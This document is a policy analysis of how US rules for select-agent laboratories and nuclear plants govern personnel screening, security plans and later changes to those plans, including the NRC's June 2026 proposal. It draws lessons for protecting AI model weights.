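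The board also worried about the effect on research. Scientists who work on dangerous pathogens can usually switch to other work, and some might do so if they had to accept medical reviews and questions about their private lives, which could leave fewer people working on vaccines. An intrusive program might also discourage staff from getting treatment for depression or alcohol problems, which would make the laboratory less safe.

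Supporters of a program argue that a record search does not show how a person behaves, and that a single mistake with anthrax or smallpox could kill thousands of people. They think it is unreasonable to wait for proof that it works, because insider attacks are too rare for a convincing study. They also argue that a national standard would make it harder for a laboratory to be lenient with a scientist who brings in large grants.

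The government settled on a compromise. A 2010 executive order told the agencies to identify the most dangerous agents and consider tougher personnel rules for them, and the 2012 revision of the regulations created Tier 1 and its suitability assessment. Laboratories had to assess people's reliability, as supporters of a program wanted, but could use their own methods, as the board preferred. This kept the burden down but left the judgement to employers, who may not want to lose the person they are assessing.

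### Does screening predict misuse?

There seems to be no study showing that suitability assessments identify people who go on to misuse pathogens, and one would be hard to do. No approved person is publicly known to have carried out an attack since federal checks began. About 9,000 people have been approved at a time over some 20 years, which gives roughly 180,000 person-years without a known attack. By a standard statistical rule for zero events, the rate is below about one attack per 60,000 person-years, with 95% confidence. But this doesn't show whether screening kept dangerous people out or whether there were almost none to begin with.

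When dangerous people are this rare, even a very good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 3 of the 8,902 people with access at the end of 2024 would misuse an agent if they could. Suppose also that an assessment catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy is generous. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

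P = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who are dangerous, s is the share of those whom the assessment catches, and f is the share of harmless people it flags. With p = 3/8,902, s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, P comes to about 0.5%. In people instead of percentages, the assessment would flag 2.4 dangerous people on average and about 445 harmless ones. For even half of the flagged people to be dangerous, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in 3,700. No known method of judging character comes close to that.

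The National Academies made the same point about lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its example was a workforce of 10,000 with 10 spies. A polygraph test set to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent employees. A test set to flag only 39 innocent employees would miss 8 of the 10 spies.

This is a strong argument against dismissing people because of a single warning sign, but a weaker one against screening as a whole, because a laboratory could respond to a flag by suspending someone's access for a week, talking to them and looking into the concern. That would be unpleasant for 445 innocent people but would not end their careers. Screening can also help prevent accidents, which are more likely when a scientist is drunk or severely depressed. Such problems are common enough for a laboratory to find them without hundreds of false alarms for each real case.

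Defense Department researchers who have collected cases of American spies found that few took their jobs intending to spy. Most decided to later, often after money trouble, a grievance or a personal crisis. If the same is true of people with access to pathogens or model weights, even a thorough check before access will miss most future offenders, and continued monitoring matters more.

### Two-person rules

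Under a two-person rule, nobody can get at the material alone. The rule does not require the laboratory to know which employee is dangerous, so false alarms are hardly a problem. In the invented example, about one person in 3,000 is dangerous. If the laboratory paired people at random, both would be dangerous in only about one pair in 9 million.

The select agent rules do not require a two-person rule, even for Tier 1. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests one as an option for work outside normal hours, when the Responsible Official or a deputy must already approve who may enter. A two-person rule might have prevented Ivins from working long evenings alone in the laboratory. But it would also double the staff needed for a night shift, which is expensive for a laboratory that has to check on infected animals every few hours.

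Nuclear rules are stricter where theft is the main concern. Fuel plants with weapons-usable material must continually observe people in areas where the material is handled, often by keeping two workers in sight of each other. Similarly, the reactor rules require both the security supervisor and the operations manager on shift to agree before anyone removes the locks that protect fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. The June proposal would delete the mixed-oxide provisions, which the NRC says it has never applied to any licensee.

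The figure of one in 9 million holds only if the two people act independently. A dangerous employee could choose a friend as a partner or deceive the partner, and a senior person could tell the other to go along. The mixed-oxide rule reduces this risk by requiring approval from managers in two different parts of the plant, but both managers answer to the same company. If its chief executive wanted the locks off, the rule would protect the fuel only if at least one manager refused.

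## Writing the security plan and having it accepted

A written security plan covers personnel checks, locks, alarms, guards, computers and emergencies. In both licensing systems, the holder writes the plan. The NRC approves a reactor's plans as part of the licence. CDC or USDA receives a laboratory's plan but approves the laboratory's certificate rather than the plan, so the laboratory is freer to rewrite its plan later.

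### What a laboratory's plan must contain

A laboratory begins with a risk assessment of its own site. Section 73.11 of the regulation in the eCFR requires the plan to be based on that assessment and to provide "graded protection", meaning stronger measures where the agent and its intended use carry more risk. The plan must be sufficient to protect the agent against unauthorised access, theft, loss or release.

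In its guidance, the Federal Select Agent Program tells holders to consider who might attack, how vulnerable the site is and how bad the consequences would be. They can assess these in numbers or words, as long as they record their method. Under the guidance, a single uncultured diagnostic specimen is low risk, a culture grown for an experiment is moderate risk, and large or highly purified quantities are high risk.

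The holder's leaders then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the holder can add security or change the work, for example by keeping less of a toxin. The program advises holders to document any risk they leave in place and why. The holder pays for the security and makes the first judgement about how much risk to accept, though an inspector may later disagree.

The guidance also lets holders ignore the possibility that a thief would make the agent more virulent, unless there are enough data to estimate a thief's ability to do so. A plan for model weights could not sensibly copy this exemption, because a thief with enough chips can train a stolen model further.

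The plan must include procedures for

- physical security, stock records and computer systems;
- cleaning, maintenance and repairs;
- removing intruders and reporting suspicious activity, to the police if it may be criminal;
- lost keys and passwords, and changes of locks or permissions when staff leave;
- shipping and receiving agents, including packages nobody expected.

The holder must also audit its stored agents when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. The program suggests that two people do routine counts and that a count after a theft start within 48 hours.

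The computer rules cover the systems that manage security and keep the records. The holder must isolate outside connections to its security systems or restrict them to authorised users. It must also limit each person's permissions to what their job requires, keep software up to date, guard against malicious code and have a backup in case the systems fail. A plan for weights would need far more detail here, because a developer's computers would hold the weights themselves, whereas a laboratory's computers control access to the pathogen.

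Some measures apply to every holder, such as locking freezers, keeping laboratories apart from public areas and recording who has an agent when it changes hands inside the building. A holder may replace even these with measures that achieve "an equivalent or greater level of security". Section 73.11 does not specify who decides whether a substitute is equivalent. In practice the holder must decide first, and the government can object when it reads the plan or inspects the site.

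### Tier 1 agents and smallpox

The requirements become more specific for Tier 1 agents, and more specific again for smallpox. Each column adds to the one before it.

| Measure | All select agents | Tier 1 | Smallpox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barriers | Locked storage, no set number of barriers | At least three | At least four, including a perimeter fence |
| Alarms | No general requirement | Intrusion detection whenever the space is empty | Alarm on entry anywhere in the storage or work space, linked to a control centre on site with staff at all hours |
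| Response | Procedures for removing intruders | Responders within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold until they arrive | Guards on site at all times who can stop the threats in the risk assessment |
| Work outside normal hours | No general requirement | Specific approval from the Responsible Official or a deputy | Notice to security staff on entering and leaving |
| People | Federal background check | Holder's suitability assessment | Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |

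The Federal Select Agent Program's examples of barriers include a card reader on the building, another on the room and a fingerprint lock on the freezer. Cameras, lights and alarms do not count, because they cannot stop anyone. A person trained to recognise and report intruders does count while physically present. During working hours, then, two locked doors and a trained scientist can make up the three barriers even if the freezer is unlocked, though this does little to prevent theft by that scientist.

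Even good locks only delay a determined thief, so somebody has to arrive in time. After the alarm sounds, the security works if

time the thief still needs to reach the agent > time responders need to arrive.

In the program's example, an intruder needs 10 minutes to break a window, walk down a hall, force a door and open the freezer. Extra security raises this to 15 minutes, and the police take 8 minutes to arrive. If the alarm sounds at the window, they arrive with 7 minutes to spare. If the only alarm is on an inner door, which the intruder reaches after 9 minutes, he needs only 6 more and the police arrive 2 minutes late. Moving the alarm outward can therefore be as useful as buying a stronger door.

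The Tier 1 rule does not always require this comparison. A holder can comply either with barriers that delay a thief until responders arrive, which satisfies the inequality, or by showing that responders will reach the first barrier within 15 minutes, a limit taken from Defense Department standards for high-consequence assets. If a holder's barriers hold for 10 minutes and the police take 14, it meets the time limit, but the thief has the vial 4 minutes before the police reach the building. The holder might still breach the general duty to have a sufficient plan, although that is harder to prove than a slow response.

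The additional smallpox rules cover details such as picture badges, patrols, tamper-evident storage and monitored cameras on the storage area. The control centre must be placed so that nobody can see into it from the perimeter. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world keep the virus, and the American one belongs to CDC. The strictest biological rules therefore show what regulators require for an exceptionally dangerous agent, but not how well a private company would comply with them.

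### A reactor's four plans

A reactor licensee writes four plans, which the NRC approves:

- The physical security plan covers barriers, searches, alarms, armed guards and the program against insiders.
- The training and qualification plan covers how the licensee selects, trains and tests its security staff.
- The safeguards contingency plan sets out who does what during an attack or other security emergency.
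- The cyber security plan protects the digital systems that the plant relies on for safety, security and emergency response.

NRC's *Preliminary Proposed Rule Language*, a staff draft of changes for new reactor designs, contains much of the wording of the reactor rule. The plans must be specific to the site. If a railway enters the protected area, for instance, the licensee must install a derailer, remove some track or restrict access to the sidings. Barriers must keep a vehicle bomb far enough away to protect the reactor and spent fuel, and staff must be able to close the barriers if the power fails.

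The security plan must work against the design basis threat. The public version, in 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die. They may attack in several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider who opens doors or disables alarms. The licensee must also prepare for an insider acting alone, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. The number of attackers and other details are secret.

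Under 10 CFR 50.13, a reactor is not required to have special protection against an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. Leaving that defence to the military is reasonable for a missile strike on a power station. But foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of model weights, so a similar rule for model weights with the same exclusion would miss one of the main dangers.

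The regulator that sets the threat also has to judge what a private company can be expected to defeat, and companies may influence that judgement. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft threat after the industry objected. The office said this created the appearance that the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against rather than on the danger itself.

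To defeat attackers, the plant must at all times be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise them. If a sensor on the fence detects movement, an operator assesses the alarm, probably with a camera, to see whether a deer or an armed group set it off. Guards interdict the attackers by getting between them and the equipment the attackers need to destroy, and neutralise them by stopping the attack, with deadly force if necessary. If the operator takes three minutes to check the camera, the guards have that much less time to respond.

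The reactor rule also calls for defence in depth, or overlapping protections, so that one failure does not expose the plant. NRC (2009) required a plant's two alarm stations to have equivalent capabilities, so that no single act by the design basis attackers could disable the key functions of both. A laboratory's response force has an easier job, because it only has to be able to interrupt a thief. The Federal Select Agent Program prefers police for this but accepts unarmed guards.

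Licensees identify target sets, which are combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to disable or prevent to cause serious damage. The guards therefore do not have to defend every building equally. If either of two pumps can cool the reactor, for example, the attackers must disable both, so the guards can concentrate on protecting one.

### Extra protection against theft

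The few private fuel plants that hold weapons-usable uranium must be able to defeat design basis threats of both theft and sabotage. The thief may be someone with authorized access.

Under 10 CFR 73.46, the plant must keep the material in special access areas inside the protected area, behind at least three physical barriers, two of them around the protected area's perimeter. Material that could be used directly in a bomb generally has to be in a vault when it is not being processed. The vault must delay a thief until guards able to defeat the design basis threat arrive. The plant also needs a tactical response team of at least five people.

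People, packages and vehicles are searched for hidden material as they leave. Waste drums get particular attention because they leave the plant routinely and people are reluctant to open them. Two people without access to the processing and storage areas must scan and seal each drum together, so an insider who hides uranium in the waste would need help from outside his department.

Separate rules in 10 CFR Part 74 cover accounting for nuclear material. The plant must be able to promptly detect a sudden loss of five formula kilograms, the quantity that puts a plant in Category I, from a single stage of processing. This accounting can reveal a theft that the exit searches missed.

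The NRC relaxes these requirements for material that is hard to carry. In 2009 it allowed reactors using certain mixed-oxide fuel to have lighter protection than the fuel's plutonium content would otherwise require. It reasoned that the size and weight of the fuel assemblies made some of the usual theft protections unnecessary.

The NRC's June 2026 proposal, *modernizing security requirements*, would also ease the rules for some dry storage facilities for spent fuel. Certain facilities outside an operating reactor's protected area could switch to lighter rules that don't require them to defend against the design basis threat. The NRC argues that sabotage would do less harm there because the casks are robust and there is no fuelled reactor.

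The stored fuel gets lighter rules because an attack on it would cause less damage. That reason does not apply to frozen weights, even though they are also stored and unused, because freezing a model does not reduce the damage a thief could do with a copy.

The rules for fuel plants may change too. According to ANS's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026), a separate NRC proposal from June includes a new exemption in the physical protection rules.

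### Submitted plans and approved plans

A laboratory must submit its current security plan when it first registers, when it renews its certificate and whenever the agency asks. Under section 73.7 in the eCFR, the agency approves the registration and later amendments to it, but the rule has no separate procedure for approving each edit to the plan.

Under the rule, holders are expected to edit the plan themselves. They must review it every year and after every drill or incident, and revise it as necessary. A holder that significantly amends the plan must give staff refresher training. The program's 2020 guidance fits this reading, because it directs holders to update the plan whenever conditions change and does not mention asking for approval first.

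The guidance makes an important exception for a Tier 1 holder's three security barriers, which the holder must list on its registration form as well as describe in its plan. Changes to the registration need advance approval, so the holder would apparently have to ask before removing a listed barrier. It could probably rewrite its procedure for escorting cleaners without asking, unless the change also altered something on the form. An AI regulator could likewise require advance approval for changes to a short list of critical protections.

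For everything else, the version in the agency's files may be out of date. Certificates last up to three years, so a holder could rewrite its plan soon after renewal and use the new version for almost three years before having to submit it. The agency can ask for the plan sooner, but it may not know that anything has changed.

A submitted plan still has legal force. The holder breaks the regulation if it doesn't implement the plan, or if the plan is too weak to protect the agent against the risk. But if the holder has already weakened the plan, an inspector can no longer hold it to the old version and has to show that the new one is insufficient.

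Once the NRC approves a reactor's security plans, the licence requires the licensee to carry them out, so failing to do something in them breaches the licence even if the plant is still secure. The approved plans are also the baseline for judging whether a later change would decrease safeguards effectiveness.

The NRC ordered reactor licensees in April 2003 to prepare for a tougher design basis threat, and finished approving their revised plans 18 months later, in October 2004. That seems reasonable for a whole industry, but an AI developer could not wait that long to fix a newly discovered flaw. An approval system would need to let the developer strengthen security first and explain afterwards.

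The NRC does not approve every new version in advance either. Its proposed overhaul of the reactor rules would have made licensees resubmit all their revised plans for approval, but the final 2009 rule required this only for the cyber security plan, which was new. Licensees could update the other three under the existing change procedures. The NRC reasoned that it had reviewed those plans in 2004, that most of the new rules resembled its earlier orders, and that many plants already followed the rest through a standard industry template.

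A template makes dozens of plans easier to review, because the reviewer can concentrate on how each site differs. A mistake in the template can also carry over to every plant. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, since the details of reactor security plans are protected information and federal law restricts the release of laboratories' security measures. Secrecy keeps the plans from attackers, but the public then has to trust the regulator's judgement of whether they are adequate.

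### Prescriptive rules and performance standards

A prescriptive rule specifies what the holder must do, such as how many guards to employ. A performance standard specifies a result the holder must achieve, such as defeating a particular attacker, and leaves the method to the holder. Both licensing systems use both kinds.

| Requirement | What is easy to verify | What is hard to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
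| At least ten armed responders at a reactor | How many are on duty | Whether ten are enough |
| Lighting of 0.2 foot-candles at a reactor | The reading on a light meter | Whether guards would notice an intruder |
| Three barriers around a Tier 1 agent | Whether the barriers exist | How long they would delay a thief |
| Defeating the design basis threat | Whether the plan addresses each kind of attack | Whether the defence would work |
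| A plan "sufficient to safeguard" a select agent | Whether the plan covers the required subjects | Whether it is sufficient, and against whom |

The June proposal would move reactor security rules further towards performance standards. It would delete the fixed minimum of ten responders and let each licensee work out how many it needs. It would also replace the required lighting level with a requirement to detect and assess intruders at all times, using any technology the licensee chooses. Many details about barriers and access control would move from the rule into voluntary guidance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that performance standards would reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping security strong.

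The argument is convincing for the lighting rule. Modern surveillance equipment can have a longer range and be more reliable than a guard looking into dim light, so a plant may be paying for lamps that add little. A prescriptive rule can also go out of date while everyone still complies with it. The reactor security rules had not been significantly revised for almost 30 years when the NRC began to rewrite them after 2001.

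The argument is less convincing for guards, because they cost money every year and the licensee would calculate how many it needs. For a new plant, the NRC would review that calculation before approving the security plan. For an existing plant that changed its program to use the new criteria, the NRC says it would verify the result through inspection. A licensee would need prior approval to rely entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site, but if it made a smaller cut to its guard force, the NRC might not inspect the change until after the guards had gone.

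An inspector can count ten guards in a few minutes, but the NRC needs a detailed analysis and probably a mock attack to find out whether six would be enough. A regulator that requires results instead of fixed numbers therefore needs more expert staff, or it will have to take the holder's word more often.

A performance standard also needs a defined attacker. For reactors, this is the design basis threat, which is only partly public. Laboratories have no common threat to plan against. The Federal Select Agent Program mentions using a design basis threat as one possible method, and notes that government facilities are most likely to have the expertise to do so. Two laboratories with the same pathogen can therefore plan for different attackers. A laboratory that wants to save money can assume a weaker one, and an inspector will find that assumption harder to dispute than a missing lock.

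## Changing an approved plan

A reactor licensee often has reason to change its security plans, for example when it puts up a new building inside the fence, replaces its cameras or decides that it is paying for more guards than it needs. Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), the licensee first judges whether the change would decrease safeguards effectiveness. If not, it can make the change at once and tell the NRC afterwards. Otherwise, it must apply for a licence amendment and wait for the NRC's decision.

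### Two routes

NRC's *Security Plan Changes* (2024), the manual for inspectors who check these changes, sets out what a licensee must show before it can skip the application:

- the plant can still detect, assess, interdict and neutralise the attackers in the design basis threat;
- the plan still meets every regulation;
- the evaluation takes account of conditions at the site, such as its size and location.

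The licensee must report the change to the NRC within two months of making it. Before putting the change into effect, it must have the necessary equipment working, the procedures written and the affected staff trained.

An amendment is slower and more public. The NRC generally publishes a notice of the application and lets affected people ask for a hearing, although the security details stay secret. The licensee also pays for the hours NRC staff spend on the review. Licensees therefore have a reason to conclude, in doubtful cases, that a change does not decrease the plan's effectiveness.

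Licensees also write procedures, which turn the plans into detailed instructions for guards. Inspectors can read these procedures, but licensees do not need to submit them for approval because the details change often. The NRC's control over a security measure therefore depends partly on whether the licensee put it in the plan or in a procedure. For example, if the plan requires a patrol every four hours, the licensee must evaluate and report any change to the interval, but it can change the interval much more easily if the plan requires only "regular patrols" and a procedure sets how often they happen.

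The same two routes exist elsewhere in nuclear licensing. Under 10 CFR 70.32, a fuel plant needs prior approval for a change that would make its security plan less effective. A separately licensed store for spent fuel has a similar rule in 10 CFR 72.186. Both facilities must report other changes within two months.

Letting the licensee decide first whether a change needs approval has advantages. If every edit needed approval, a plant might wait months to install better cameras, and NRC staff would spend much of their time reviewing minor corrections, such as updated telephone numbers. The system works well for changes that clearly strengthen security or clearly do not affect it. The difficult cases are changes that save money and that the licensee says will not weaken security.

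### The three screening questions

By the 1990s licensees were applying the rule inconsistently. A group reviewing the NRC's regulations had also recommended that licensees make more changes without asking first. The agency decided to clarify the rule instead of rewriting it, and in October 1995 it sent all reactor licensees a document called Generic Letter 95-08. In it, NRC (1995) suggested three questions:

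1. Does the change delete or contradict any regulatory requirement?
2. Would it decrease the overall performance of the security system against the design basis threat?
3. If the NRC has approved an alternative to a standard requirement at this plant, would the change decrease the overall performance that the plant needs?

A licensee that could justify answering no to all three questions could go ahead with the change. Answering the third question requires the licensee to consider why it promised a measure. For example, if the NRC had let a plant omit a standard barrier because the plant offered an extra camera, the plant could not later remove the camera just because no regulation mentions it.

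The word "overall" lets licensees weaken one part of a plan if they strengthen another, as long as the whole plan still provides the required protection.

The letter came with ten examples of changes that licensees had made without approval and the NRC had accepted. One concerned plans that required two armed officers whenever the vehicle gate was open. The NRC accepted one officer if staff in an alarm station were watching the gate by camera. It reasoned that a second armed officer would deter few attackers, and that someone watching from the alarm station would be in the best position to send help. Without a camera, the plant still needed two officers, but only one had to be armed.

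The letter also listed ten changes that the NRC would not allow by this route. One, proposed at public meetings, was to eliminate the secondary alarm station. The regulations required a second station, so the proposal failed the first question, and an analysis of the plant's overall security could not have changed that. A licensee that wanted to operate with one station would have needed an exemption.

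In eight of the ten rejected cases, the NRC cited a specific provision that the change would have broken. The other two were a proposal to test guards with weapons or ammunition they did not use on duty, and a plan that did not specify which posts were armed. The NRC chose these cases as illustrations, so they are not a fair sample of all rejected changes. Still, they suggest that most rejected changes failed on the first question, which takes the least judgement to answer. If a regulator replaces specific requirements with general ones, it will have fewer easy grounds for refusing a change.

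The NRC replaced the letter with a revised version in April 2014. It had reorganised the reactor rule by then, so the paragraph numbers in the original questions were out of date. For example, the minimum number of armed responders had moved from paragraph (h) to paragraph (k). The 2024 manual uses the same basic test, but it lists the four capabilities a plant must maintain, and inspectors must look for any weakness that a change creates at that site.

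### From 15 armed responders to ten

In the manual's worked example, a plant has 15 armed responders and the legal minimum is ten. The licensee wants to cut the number to ten without asking the NRC.

Ten responders would still meet the minimum, so the cut does not contradict a requirement. The licensee must then evaluate whether the plant would keep its four capabilities. Cameras and alarm operators do most of the detecting and assessing, so the evaluation would mainly concern whether ten people could get between the attackers and the equipment they want to destroy, and then stop them. If the licensee finds that they could, it may remove five posts and report the change within two months. If it finds that the site needs 12, it can go no lower than 12. It cannot go down to nine by this route, whatever it finds, because nine is below the minimum.

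A lot of money can depend on the answer. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. Five posts require 21 full-time jobs, before allowing for holidays and training.

The NRC decides whether a change has made a security plan less effective by comparing the new plan with the legal requirements, not with the previously approved plan. If a plant cuts its guards from 15 to ten and can still defeat the design basis threat, the NRC doesn't count this as a decrease in effectiveness, even though ten guards give less protection than 15 if nothing else changes. The approved plan is binding until the licensee changes it, but the licensee can remove any protection beyond the legal requirements without NRC approval if its own evaluation supports the change.

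There is a sensible argument for this. If a plant's operator always needed permission to remove an extra guard, it would hesitate to add one. A company that wanted to try a stronger defence for a year would risk having to pay for it indefinitely.

On the other hand, spare guards protect against mistakes in the evaluation and against attackers stronger than the plan assumes. When the NRC toughened the design basis threat in 2003, plans that covered only the earlier threat turned out to be inadequate. Plants with many spare guards would have been better protected until they revised their plans.

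The licensee also has a conflict of interest, because it both makes the evaluation and saves the wages. This can bias the evaluation even without dishonesty. Evaluating a mock attack requires many uncertain estimates, such as how fast attackers can cut through a door, and someone who hopes for a particular result can choose each one from the favourable end of a reasonable range.

### How small changes add up

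All ten changes the NRC accepted in 1995 made security cheaper or easier to run. They included fewer patrols, fewer levels of security management, unarmed watchmen in place of some armed guards, extra duties for armed responders and fewer specially controlled doors. The NRC gave a plausible reason for each. But a plant that adopted all of them would have noticeably different security from what the NRC originally approved.

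One change can also undermine the reason for accepting another. The NRC accepted fewer controlled doors inside a plant unless the plant's defence relied on those doors to detect or delay attackers. It accepted extra duties for armed responders if they could drop those duties immediately. If a plant made both changes and its responders took longer than expected to drop their extra duties, it might come to need the delay from the doors it had stopped controlling.

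For example, suppose attackers need 12 minutes after the first alarm to reach a vital pump, and guards need 8 minutes to get into position to stop them, so the plant has a margin of 4 minutes. The plant then makes three changes, each of which reduces the margin by 1.5 minutes, either by speeding up the attackers or by slowing down the guards.

| After | Margin if assessed against the original plan | Actual margin |
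| --- | --- | --- |
| First change | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Second change | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Third change | 2.5 minutes | Guards arrive 0.5 minutes late |

A licensee that recalculated the whole defence each time would reject the third change, while one that adjusted its original analysis for only the latest change would approve all three. Even the licensee that recalculated everything could legally end up with a margin of one minute instead of four.

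The NRC's manual tells inspectors to know the history of changes at a plant, so that a series of them does not gradually erode the basis on which the NRC granted the licence. But the manual does not set a number of changes after which the licensee must submit the whole plan for approval again. An AI regulator that copied the two routes could add such a limit, or could require a developer to recalculate its whole defence with every change.

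### The yearly check

Under the 2024 manual, an inspector checks security plan changes at each plant once a year. The NRC allots six to eight hours for all the changes the licensee has reported since the last inspection. A separate inspection covers changes to the cyber security plan.

The inspector confirms that the reports arrived on time and selects changes that could have weakened security. The inspector asks for evidence about these changes, such as exercise results, maps or calculations of a bomb's effects. The inspector can interview guards and walk around the site, but can also do the whole inspection from an office. If the work would take more than eight hours, the inspector should ask headquarters for help. Headquarters staff also screen some changes, and the inspector reads their reviews.

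Eight hours is probably enough to notice that a licensee has not done a calculation, but not to redo one that it has done. Checking a cut from 15 responders to 10 would mean examining the assumptions about every likely route of attack, and several other changes might have to be checked the same day.

The check can also come late. A licensee might make a change just under two months before an inspection and report it just after the inspector has finished. The next inspector would see it a year later, about 14 months after the change. If the licensee had judged wrongly, the plant could have been inadequately protected throughout.

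Passing the inspection is not approval. The NRC's suggested wording for the inspection report is that the changes "remain subject to future NRC inspection in their entirety". A licensee therefore cannot later claim that the NRC agreed to a change. But a plan can also differ more from the approved version each year without anyone at the NRC approving the current one.

The NRC may already have replaced this procedure. On April 3, 2026, the commission voted to refocus its security inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the new approach will use about half the previous resources. Inspectors are to assess a plant's security activities as a whole instead of working through a list of separate requirements. The American Nuclear Society says the overhaul includes the procedure on security plan changes, so the budget of six to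 eight hours may no longer apply.

Looking at the plant as a whole could make it easier to notice the combined effect of many small changes, but inspectors with half the time will find it harder to check the calculations behind any one change.

### Departures in an emergency

Sometimes a plant cannot wait even for its own evaluation. If a fire threatens the reactor, guards may need to let a fire engine through the gate without searching it. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a licensee may depart from the conditions of its licence in an emergency if

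- it needs to act immediately to protect public health and safety;
- no action within the licence conditions that would protect the public adequately is immediately apparent.

At least one licensed senior operator must approve the departure before it happens. Senior operators direct the people at the reactor's controls, and each holds a personal licence from the NRC. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler can approve the departure instead. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines a certified fuel handler as an operator without a licence who has qualified through an NRC-approved training program.

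The reactor security rule has a similar exception for severe weather, such as a hurricane that would endanger guards at outdoor posts. Here too, a licensed senior operator must approve the suspension, but with advice from the security supervisor or manager. The licensee must restore the suspended measures as soon as conditions permit and must report the suspension.

These rules give the decision to a person on shift whose licence the NRC can revoke. A chief executive without such a licence cannot authorise a suspension alone. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for urgent access to frozen weights, by naming in advance a few people who must approve it and who would be personally accountable for a false emergency.

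### A stricter rule for classified information

The NRC also regulates licensees that hold classified information, such as the companies that make fuel for the Navy. Under 10 CFR 95.19, these licensees need approval from the NRC, or from another federal agency that oversees their classified work, before they change their security procedures and controls, location or floor plan.

A company can make minor changes without advance approval but must report them within 30 days. The rule's examples are a new patrol routine that still meets the minimum requirements and a new facility security officer. Calling a new security officer a minor change is odd, since replacing the head of security can affect security more than changing the floor plan. By contrast, a laboratory with select agents needs advance approval for a new Responsible Official.

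Unlike under the reactor rule, a company must ask about any substantial change, even one it thinks would improve security, so it cannot decide for itself that a change removes only unnecessary margin. It still has to decide which changes are minor, but that is usually easier than judging whether a smaller guard force could defeat an armed attack.

Laboratories have much more freedom, since they review their own plans each year and need advance approval only for edits that also change their registration.

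| What the holder wants to change | Who decides first | When the government learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor plan, with no decrease in effectiveness | Licensee | Within two months afterwards |
| Reactor plan, with a decrease | NRC | Before the change |
| Detailed reactor security procedures | Licensee | If an inspector looks |
| Security procedures for classified information | NRC or another agency | Before the change, unless it is minor |
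| Laboratory plan, with no change to the registration | Laboratory | At renewal, on request or at an inspection |

Of everything in the table, classified information is the most like model weights, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so counting the documents in a safe would not reveal the theft. Requiring prior approval for changes to a security plan would also be less of a burden for frozen weights than for a reactor, since the developer should seldom need to change how it protects the stored file. The requirement would need an exception that lets developers repair security flaws quickly, which the rule for classified information does not clearly provide unless the repair counts as minor.

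### What the June 2026 proposal would change

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would keep the wording of 50.54(p) but change the requirements against which licensees measure a decrease in effectiveness. This could matter more than a change in wording. Plants that comply with the present rules would not have to do anything, but they could switch to the new criteria through the 50.54(p) process.

The proposal would delete the fixed minimum. At the plant that has already gone from 15 responders to ten, for example, a further cut to eight would no longer contradict a specific requirement. If the licensee's evaluation supported eight, it could apparently make the cut first and report it within two months.

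Licensees of some spent fuel stores could switch in the same way to the lighter rules that omit the design basis threat. Today they must ask the NRC for an exemption or for approval of alternative measures. Under the proposal, they would submit a revised plan through the route for changes that do not decrease effectiveness. The revised plan would count as equally effective even though it no longer had to defeat the attackers defined in the design basis threat, because the legal requirement would have fallen.

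The proposal would also give separately licensed spent fuel stores 12 months instead of two to report changes they made without approval. The NRC argues that this is safe because the longer deadline covers only changes that do not decrease a plan's effectiveness. That reasoning is weak because the licensee decides whether a change decreases effectiveness, and the NRC uses the report to check that decision.

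Reactor licensees could use technology instead of meeting two current requirements, without prior approval, if they described the substitute in the plan and kept a technical justification. The requirements are that a person with authority over the security force be on site at all times, and that the control room and certain guard posts be bullet-resistant. Most other substitutes would still need approval.

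The NRC would keep the prior approval rule for classified information. The only change would be that companies would no longer have to resubmit their full security plan for classified material every five years.

Many of the other changes concern training and testing, or how licensees handle information about their own security:

| Requirement | Now | Proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical drills at reactors | Four a year | Two a year |
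| Each reactor guard's part in a full mock attack | Every year | Every three years |
| Independent review of a reactor's security program | At least every 24 months | At intervals that depend on risk |
| On-the-job training for guards | 40 hours | As many hours as the licensee judges necessary |
| Protected details of security plans | On computers with no network connection | Staff could view them over a network, with controls against copying |

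Every reactor licensee would still have to hold at least one full mock attack a year. Fuel plants with weapons-usable uranium would hold at most three exercises a year instead of four.

The last row of the table is relevant to model weights. The file would stay on a computer in a locked container, and authorised staff could view it on their screens but not move it to their own machines. The NRC says the present restrictions are out of line with the design basis threat, which focuses on non-state attackers, so a developer worried about foreign intelligence services could not rely on that argument.

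Parts of the proposal would make security stricter. The rules for moderate amounts of special nuclear material date from 1979, and studies after the September 2001 attacks found risks that those rules did not address. The NRC would require holders to detect theft promptly and to delay anyone trying to take a large amount. It would also gain the power to add or remove measures based on the risk at each site.

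### The savings and the dispute

The NRC estimates the total saving at $45.2 million to $51.8 million a year, depending on the discount rate, and more than 99% of it would go to industry. The agency counts 56 respondents under its physical protection rules, so the average saving would be roughly $0.8 million to $0.9 million each. The savings would not fall evenly, however, and some come from changes to drug testing.

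That average is small compared with the possible saving on guards. Assuming, for illustration, that a guard costs $100,000 a year, removing five round-the-clock posts would save one plant about $2.1 million a year. The NRC therefore probably did not assume that most plants would make cuts that large. If they did, both the savings and the loss of margin would be larger than the estimate implies.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their defences. The group said this would leave plants more vulnerable to attacks that could melt a reactor's core and spread radioactive contamination, and that the purpose was simply to save the owners money.

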